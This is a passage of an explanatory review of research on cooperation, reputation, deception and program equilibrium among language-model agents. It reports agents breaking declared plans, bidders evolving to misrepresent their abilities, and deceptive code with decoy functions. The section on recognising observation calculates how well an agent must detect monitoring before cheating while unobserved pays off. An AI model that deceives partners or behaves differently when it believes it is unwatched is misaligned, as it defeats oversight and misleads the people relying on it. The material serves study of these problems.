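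Selection also works differently in these populations, because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during the experiment. Researchers instead copy whole agents that earn more. An agent may be a model, a set of instructions for a model, or a strategy that a model has written. Copying, like inheritance, passes on an agent's private conduct along with its public conduct, so in principle such populations could favour genuine cooperators.

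### Reputation, contracts and four games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. They instructed every model to maximise its own points. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge the lowest price.

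Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Under reputation, each player met a new partner at random every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a mediator move for them according to a published plan. For example, the mediator might cooperate for everyone if all players delegated and defect otherwise.

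Under contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on their moves. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation gives 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing. If both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other 2, a cooperator gets 2 whatever the other player does, and a defector gets 1. Ann and Bob would cooperate equally well under this contract, because neither could gain by defecting.

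The table gives average welfare across the four games, on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Even mix of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not run |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not run |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

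The fuller reputation mechanism raised welfare from 7% to 23% of the way to the optimum, while contracts brought it to 80%. Both results are for an even mix of models, before any selection. Tewolde and colleagues report that selection then brought cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. They could not run the selection procedure for reputation, because it needs a payoff for each fixed combination of models, and under reputation the partners keep changing.

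Reputation worked poorly, even though it can in theory support full cooperation. In the first round, before any agent had a record, most of the models often chose to free-ride in the public goods game and to undercut in the Traveler's Dilemma. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Timing may explain part of that difference, since agents lack a history only at the start, before cooperation has had time to break down. But cooperation under reputation also rose when further rounds became less likely. A good record should have been less valuable then, so the models do not seem to have accounted for its value.

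The agents used the same information well when they had no reason to exploit it. In a stag hunt, both forms of reputation raised the average payoff from 3.7 to at least 4.9, close to the 5 that populations reached after selection.

The agents could not choose their partners, so a good record could get an agent better treatment from the partners it met, but not more or better partners. The 23% is therefore weak evidence about what reputation would achieve if agents could refuse a bad partner and look for another.

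### What the selection removed

The selection procedure was a version of the replicator dynamics that started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Each step multiplied a model's share by a factor that grew with its payoff, then rescaled the shares. A payoff advantage of one point makes a model's share grow about 10% per step relative to a rival's. An advantage of 0.1 points that lasted all 1,000 steps would give a model about 22,000 times its rival's share.

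No model changed its behaviour during this process. Suppose one model cooperates with its own copies but defects against a second model, which always defects. In an even mix, about a quarter of random pairs cooperate. Once the second model is gone, every pair cooperates, although the first model's policy hasn't changed. The jump from 59% to 99% under repetition likewise comes from a change in which models play.

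Selection did remove some defectors. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the even mix. As the population changed, its relative payoff fell, and it finished second from last.

But the same procedure also removed cooperators when cooperation was not rewarded. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, and selection drove it out. It also lost out under contracts, where it was one of the models that occasionally defected. Its written reasoning suggests that it was not committed to either cooperating or defecting, since it sometimes identified the best move and then chose at random instead, to "stay unpredictable".

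The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, but like the other recent models, they almost always defected when no mechanism was in place. That condition, a single round with no later consequences, is close to the test of genuine cooperation set out at the start, and they failed it. The models' explanations also fit instrumental cooperation, since they most often justified a cooperative move by their own payoff or by what would be stable play among rational agents. (The version of Gemini without written reasoning gave no explanations.) Selection thus removed defectors because the mechanism had made cooperation the better way to earn a high payoff.

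The models were told to maximise points, which limits what the results show about the models themselves. A model that defects after being told to think only of its own score may simply be following instructions. It might have cooperated in the same game if the experimenter had given it no goal.

### Selection among written strategies

Another way to study selection is to have models write strategies that compete with each other. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, following a method that Willis and colleagues had applied to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turned them into code. The strategies played each other for 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section.

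The simulation then applied selection to the attitudes in populations of 12 agents, using a Moran process. Each step copied one agent, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and removed another, until only one attitude was left. Each model wrote strategies under three styles of prompt, which gave 12 combinations of model and prompt. When the attitudes started with equal shares, the cooperative one won most often in ten combinations and the neutral one in the other two. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

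Under the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned a payoff of 3 per round with each other, while its aggressive ones earned about 1.08 against them. An agent with the cooperative attitude therefore averaged about 2.3 in the starting population, and an aggressive one about 1.1. The cooperative strategies were highly conditional, cooperating with aggressive opponents only about 3% of the time. They won through partner control, answering defection with defection over a long partnership.

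Results differed considerably between providers. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive result, in which the aggressive attitude won 77% of runs. But eight of the 12 agents in those runs started out aggressive, so that attitude would have won 67% by chance. A tenth of all moves also flipped at random, which can set off retaliation between agents that meant to cooperate. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different selection process, found that newer models made outcomes worse. The general tendency towards cooperation may therefore not extend to larger populations.

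Selection can also change a trait that is not rewarded. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic problems. The copies differed only in their prompts, and new agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model produced, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have chosen to sacrifice accuracy.

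Price's equation describes this effect. Accuracy and length were strongly correlated, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Agents could become less honest in a similar way, without any of them planning to deceive. For example, choosers might prefer agents that agree to terms quickly, while honest agents are slower because they first check what they can deliver.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control population in which agents left and reproduced at random. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant but may reflect a bias in how the model rewrites prompts. They point out that a 2024 experiment on cooperation by Vallinder and Hughes lacked such a control. In that experiment, agents passed advice on giving to later generations, and cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell with GPT-4o. Either trend could come entirely from how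 the models wrote new strategies rather than from selection.

### Cooperation out of habit

Some models cooperate even when it benefits nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a six-player game in which each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a known probability. The group does best if everyone contributes 20 units in total when that probability is above one half, and if nobody contributes when it is below.

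Four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk of catastrophe. When the risk was zero, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but the other four models still contributed averages of 18 to 37 units. These contributions helped neither the model nor the group, because no catastrophe could happen.

These models were more like the cleaner fish that kept holding back after the plates had stopped reacting than like genuine cooperators. An experimenter who saw them give up their own payoff might miss the difference. The game was also unsuitable for testing untraceable defection, because every player saw every contribution.

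When asked separately whether paying or keeping gave the higher average payoff, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. But their payments in the game barely changed with the risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain why they paid when there was some risk, but not why they paid when there was none.

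The original instructions did not say what a player should aim for. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37. For most of these models, then, one sentence in the instructions could remove the habit of contributing at zero risk. This matters to an agent choosing a partner because a model's habits may be widely known while its owner's instructions are private.

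In comparable games, people react more than language models do to losing a lasting partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. No model's cooperation rate fell more than one that went from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. Most of these models were therefore not cooperating just to keep a partner, but this could reflect insensitivity to the rules as easily as a commitment to cooperate.

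When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever models earned more, the result depended on the size of the population. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the other five players pay 20 each, the pool reaches 118, which is 2 short of the target. With a 90% risk of losing whatever they have left, Qwen3-235B can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each. Everyone would have kept 20 if Qwen3-235B had paid once more, but it still does better than the other five.

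In a population of six, an agent is compared only with its five partners, and selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90% risk, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model picked at random. In a population of 30, agents at a table that misses the target also compete with agents at tables that reach it and keep about 20 units each. When the risk was moderate or high, selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always pays exactly its share. Comparing agents only with their immediate partners can therefore favour a model whose groups miss the target more often. The winners could change under weaker selection or when one of the five models was left out.

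### Gossip, declarations and advertising

Language lets agents report on one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), randomly paired agents play a donation game in which a donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gains *b*. No pair meets twice, and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. After each round, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, some more critical than others.

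If future donors help only agents with a clean record, an agent that donates loses *c* now and gains *b* one round later. When future payoffs are discounted by a factor *γ* per round and the game has no known last round, giving is worthwhile if *γb* is at least *c*. Without gossip or any other public record, a self-interested agent has no reason to give. In that condition, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave, but GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time.

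Gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and they could discount false messages by checking them against their own experience. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace messages in ordinary language. Zhu and colleagues also found that models built for extended reasoning cooperated more instrumentally, helping when reputation made it worthwhile and holding back when it did not, whereas ordinary chat models often gave too much. But the recipient always saw what the donor had done, so the experiment cannot show how either kind of model would treat a partner who could never find out.

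In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) compared what agents announced with what they did in a game where 20 agents, all run by gpt-5-mini, competed over industry, military force and a shared natural resource. Each agent could tell its neighbours whom it planned to attack next turn, if anyone. Across about 18,700 declarations, 44% did not match the agent's next act when the instructions didn't mention lying. When the instructions permitted lying, 65% did not match.

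Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may announce a plan sincerely and change it when its neighbours' forces change. The 44% is therefore a better measure of how unreliable the declarations were than of how often agents meant to deceive. In most mismatches, agents either did not carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one they had announced. Only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack.

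An agent choosing a partner would want to know what share of peace promises other agents broke, which depends on how many they made. If 10% of all declarations promised peace and 2% were peace promises that agents later broke, they would have broken one promise in five.

When agents were shown how reliable each neighbour's past declarations had been, they committed fewer of these betrayals, but the overall rate of mismatches stayed about the same. One possible reason is that a bad record had no definite consequence for an agent. Agents could not replace their neighbours, and the game had no deals from which to exclude unreliable ones.

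*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies competition to be chosen more directly. Two agents bid for a client's contract in scenarios from technology consulting to retail. Each has a private profile of its abilities, limits, costs and timelines, and revises its strategy as the bidding continues. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the bidders came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. This fits the argument that partner choice rewards signals of cooperation, although the bidders exaggerated what they could do rather than how faithfully they would cooperate.

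Few experiments let language models leave a partner. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) let players end a match and move to a new opponent, but it did not examine partner selection in depth, and its tournament had only two teams of three. Tewolde and colleagues mention freedom to leave as a case between repetition and reputation but did not test it. There is still no good language-model counterpart to the experiments in which reinforcement learners discovered Out-for-Tat.

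### How much faking takes

The claim that sincerity takes less effort than mimicry assumes that a mimic has to work to produce the right signals and to recognise safe chances to cheat. A language model can produce the signals with very little effort. In the sustainability game, a false declaration was as easy to send as a true one, and a bidder can describe abilities it lacks in the same number of words as abilities it has. Keeping a false story consistent over many conversations may be harder, but none of these experiments measured how much harder.

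Reasoning about when to cheat can reduce an agent's income. In Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, an answer earned 100 units and each token used subtracted one. An agent that used 50 tokens to consider whether anyone was watching would lose half its income for the round. Selection there would favour agents that acted without checking, whether they always cooperated or always defected. If the same 50 tokens took only a thousandth of a deal's value, checking every time would barely reduce an agent's income.

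Penalizing agents for reasoning also has a drawback for honest agents, which may need to work out what a fair division is or what they have promised. The arithmetic agents became less accurate as they wrote less.

### Recognising when someone is watching

A mimic may also misjudge whether anyone will find out. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model recognised it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

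Whether cheating pays can depend on how well an agent recognises that it is being observed. The agent described earlier gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 if a partner finds out, so cheating pays only when the risk of discovery is below 20%. Suppose that someone observes half of its interactions and that every observed offence comes to light. If the agent cannot tell which interactions are observed, it does best never to cheat. Suppose instead that it recognises some of the observed interactions, never mistakes an unobserved one for an observed one, and cheats whenever it does not recognise that it is observed. At a recognition rate of 20.6%, about 44% of the interactions in which it cheats are observed, so cheating still loses. Cheating pays only if the agent recognises more than 75% of observed interactions.

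That threshold depends on how common observation is. If someone observes only a quarter of the interactions, recognising more than 25% of those is enough. Better recognition removes some of the mistakes that made selective cheating a bad policy, and perfect recognition removes them all. A sincere agent would then need another source of advantage, such as partners who can read its disposition directly.

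Commitment is also harder to measure when agents can recognise tests. If an agent recognises a supposedly untraceable chance to defect as a test, its cooperation shows only how it behaves when it knows it is being observed.

However, the 20.6% figure cannot be used directly in this calculation. It comes from one training run and does not show how often other models recognise a test. A selective cheat also needs to know when an ordinary interaction is unobserved, which is different from recognising an evaluation. Researchers who judge recognition from a model's written reasoning will miss cases where the model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them, and they may count passing remarks that don't affect its behaviour.

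An agent that recognizes every test might still cooperate just as often when it believes it is unobserved. An experimenter could check this by giving the agent the same chance to defect profitably and untraceably in two settings, one that it usually takes for a test and one that it usually takes for real use, and comparing how often it defects in each.

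## Inspecting the agent instead of its signals

Choosers so far have had to infer a partner's disposition from its record, promises or manner. But one program can sometimes read another's code before dealing with it. If the code determines what an agent will do, a chooser can select on the disposition itself, and a mimic has no separate signal to copy. Reading code could also make checking easier, which in Frank's model raises the share of genuine cooperators.

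### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns a move, and the players get the usual payoffs for those moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what he called program equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

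The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. Suppose both players submit it in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from the first section. The texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's CliqueBot defects. Neither player gains by switching, even though there is no later round in which to retaliate. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

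CliqueBot works like a green beard that defectors can't fake, because the mark is the whole program and a defector that copied it would become a cooperator. But CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so if one player renames a variable or adds a space, the two programs defect against each other. In a population with ten such versions in equal numbers, only one random meeting in ten leads to cooperation, and the average payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Players could give the program a list of other texts to accept, but somebody would first have to check that each one would cooperate in return.

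### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can code statements about programs as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

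When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with their code. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb determines which occurs. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement.

Call the two FairBots F and G, and take the statement "F and G both cooperate".

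1. If the system can prove this statement, F can find a proof that G cooperates, and G can find a proof that F cooperates.
2. On finding such a proof, each program cooperates, because its code tells it to. The statement would therefore be true if the system could prove it, and the system can establish this from the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

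The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but the result still holds if it can search through long enough proofs.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They imagine a person with a cold playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet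 both.

The table gives each row program's payoff against each column program, and its average payoff in a population with equal numbers of all four.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does best, but it isn't a genuine cooperator in the sense used here, because it exploits any partner that cannot respond to what it does. Partner choice could make this worse, because a PrudentBot that could read every candidate would pick CooperateBot and get a payoff of 5, much as the reinforcement learners at first picked cooperative partners to exploit them.

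Other readers could refuse to deal with PrudentBot for this reason. Barasz and colleagues show that if two programs of this general kind ever act differently, some third program cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. So even with perfect inspection, which disposition spreads also depends on what the readers reward.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated this kind of selection. They applied the replicator dynamics to eight programs that could read each other completely, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, which is a FairBot with a limited search. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was sometimes the only survivor, but more often it coexisted with CooperateBot and one other program. (Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length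 of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about it, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation.)

CooperateBot could survive because DupocBot kept defectors out. In this version of the game, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 3. If a share *p* of the population is DupocBot and the rest is CooperateBot, a new DefectBot averages 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 2 only if *p* is below one third. But once defectors are gone, DupocBot earns no more than CooperateBot, so selection doesn't keep its share above a third. If searching for proofs reduced its payoff even slightly, DupocBot would decline until defectors could return, just as Frank's cooperators stop checking when mimics are rare.

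### Cooperation by simulation

A program could avoid proofs by simulating the other program. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and none of them finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move.

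Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program meets a copy of itself. It simulates the copy, which simulates the original, and so on, until one run hits the one-in-twenty chance and cooperates. That takes 20 runs on average. Each earlier run then copies the move of the run it simulated, so the program cooperates. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates only 5% of the time, so DefectBot averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, while a player who submitted a copy of the program would get 3. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with the simulated move in place of the partner's last one.

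Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation treats two programs alike if they act alike, and that it works on programs nobody can interpret. It is harder to use with three or more players because the simulations multiply. A program with two partners has to simulate both, so at the same ε each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, and the tenth generation contains about 600.

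Players don't have to agree beforehand on how to inspect each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a FairBot that searches for proofs will cooperate with one that simulates its opponent.

### Programs written by language models

People designed all the programs above. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs instead. They first tested how well models could read strategies by asking them to predict whether each of 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names disguised, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, though nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader.

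In the main experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Each program received the opponent's current code. Before writing its next program, an agent could also read the opponent's previous program and the results so far.

The researchers gave each agent one of three objectives. Payoff-maximising agents only had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead their opponents whenever it helped, including through how their code looked.

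The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gets a point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game. They tried to exploit opponents more often than the other types did, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they exploited cooperative agents only moderately. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to search through possible moves while appearing to follow a simple rule, using a decoy function and comments that misdescribed the method. The finished program contained neither, and a careful reader could have found the loop that tried each move and predicted the opponent's reply.

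Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used average payoffs to work out which objectives would spread under the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an entirely cooperative population was stable, but so was an entirely deceptive one, and the outcome depended on the starting shares. Readable code therefore did not reliably drive out agents with instructions to deceive. (Those instructions don't show how the agents treated each other, and two deceptive agents could have settled into tit-for-tat.)

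The experiment gives only limited evidence about inspection. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and relied more on the history of play afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents soon replaced the code-reading parts with simple reciprocal rules. Because each match had ten rounds, much of the cooperation was probably ordinary partner control.

### Cooperating with similar agents

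*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that CliqueBot is an extreme case of a more general approach, cooperating with agents that make decisions in a similar way. Requiring agents to be similar instead of identical could make such cooperation less brittle.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried this with pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, which independently wrote programs to judge how similar the opponent's code was. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at the start and using something like tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Those suggestions could have produced much of the cooperation without any recognition of similarity.

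Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, set out how similarity could make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. Let *b* be the probability that a partner would change its move in the same way as the agent does. Suppose both intend to cooperate, with the payoffs from the first section, and the agent considers defecting. It would get 1 if its partner changed too and 5 if its partner did not, an average of

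*b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b*.

If *b* is above one half, this is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. At a similarity of 80%, for example, defecting would earn it 1.8.

Many philosophers and economists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's, so the agent gets more by defecting whatever the partner does. Others reply that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues use the calculation mainly to describe how language models behave, and don't try to settle the dispute.

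Nine models played a single Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was highest at a score of 80%, where it cooperated 70% of the time, and fell to zero at higher scores.

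The models' written reasoning relied heavily on their own payoff at every score, so most of this cooperation seems to have been instrumental. Kundu and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

A similarity score should count only if it is based on something relevant to the partner's next move. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, an expert-level exam, and random die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score was based on the random sequences. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25%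 and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers. In the other, a model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were. The models then played using these scores. The table gives their average payoffs, where 1 means that everyone defects and 2 that everyone cooperates.

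| Source of the score | Score from matching answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Problems in decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam, the models' answers matched so rarely that the calculated similarity scores led to almost constant defection. When the same models rated their similarity themselves, they gave high ratings and often cooperated. Their ratings were lower when they saw only the answers without the explanations, so a partner's explanations made it seem more similar to them than its decisions did.

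The mistaken ratings raised average payoffs in this experiment, but they would also help a defector that mimics cooperators. It could explain itself in its judge's style or present a high score from an irrelevant test, and most of the models tested would then have cooperated with it. A score meant to measure how an agent decides can become another signal to fake. Later models may examine the source of a score more critically.

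### From short programs to trained networks

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. A trained neural network adds further difficulties.

The code that runs a network mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and no single weight contains a rule such as "cooperate if the partner will". Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation requires no proof, but it shows only how the network responds to the inputs tested. If a network cooperates unless a message contains a certain phrase, simulations without that phrase will show only cooperation,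 however many are run.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose each player can change its program's move to any other without changing what the other player observes about the program. The stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised choices) are then the same as if neither player could read the other's program, which in a single Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Black-box testing, in which a partner sees only how an agent responds to test inputs, allows this kind of concealment. It deters defection only if the agent can't distinguish a test from a real interaction, and some language models have become better at recognising tests.

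Partial information about an opponent can sometimes be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of their eight programs probabilities for which program it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with was high enough. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

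When programs required a probability of 80% and the information came from programs' behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough when programs required a probability of 50%, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

A chooser may therefore not need to understand a network completely. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability research, which looks for meaningful structure in a network's internal computations, to help provide partial information. But their simulations used a fixed set of eight programs, so no defector could adapt to what the others could observe. If developers trained networks to pass an inspection, some networks might learn to pass it without becoming more cooperative.

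A chooser also needs to know that the program it has read is the one that will run. In a program game, the organiser runs exactly what each player submits. Elsewhere, an agent could show a partner FairBot's code and then run DefectBot, so seeing the code would be no more reliable than hearing a promise. With a language-model agent, checking the weights isn't enough to know how it will behave. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A single sentence in private instructions can stop a usually cooperative model from cooperating, as the experiments on contributing to a common pool showed.

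To avoid these problems, a model can write a short program that plays on its behalf, and a trusted third party can run it. The partner can then read a few dozen lines of code instead of billions of weights. Duclaux and colleagues used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to verify how small programs play against each other, although some pairings remain unresolved. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't attempt formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models could be formally verified.

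Such a program commits its author only for the game it plays. The agents in the experiment wrote a new program for every match, so a cooperative program in one match didn't guarantee another in the next. A cooperative program also doesn't show that its author is committed to cooperating. If partners read the code before they play, Bob will submit FairBot as readily as Ann does, because FairBot earns him 3 and DefectBot would earn him 1. If he then meets someone who can't read his code, he can submit DefectBot instead.
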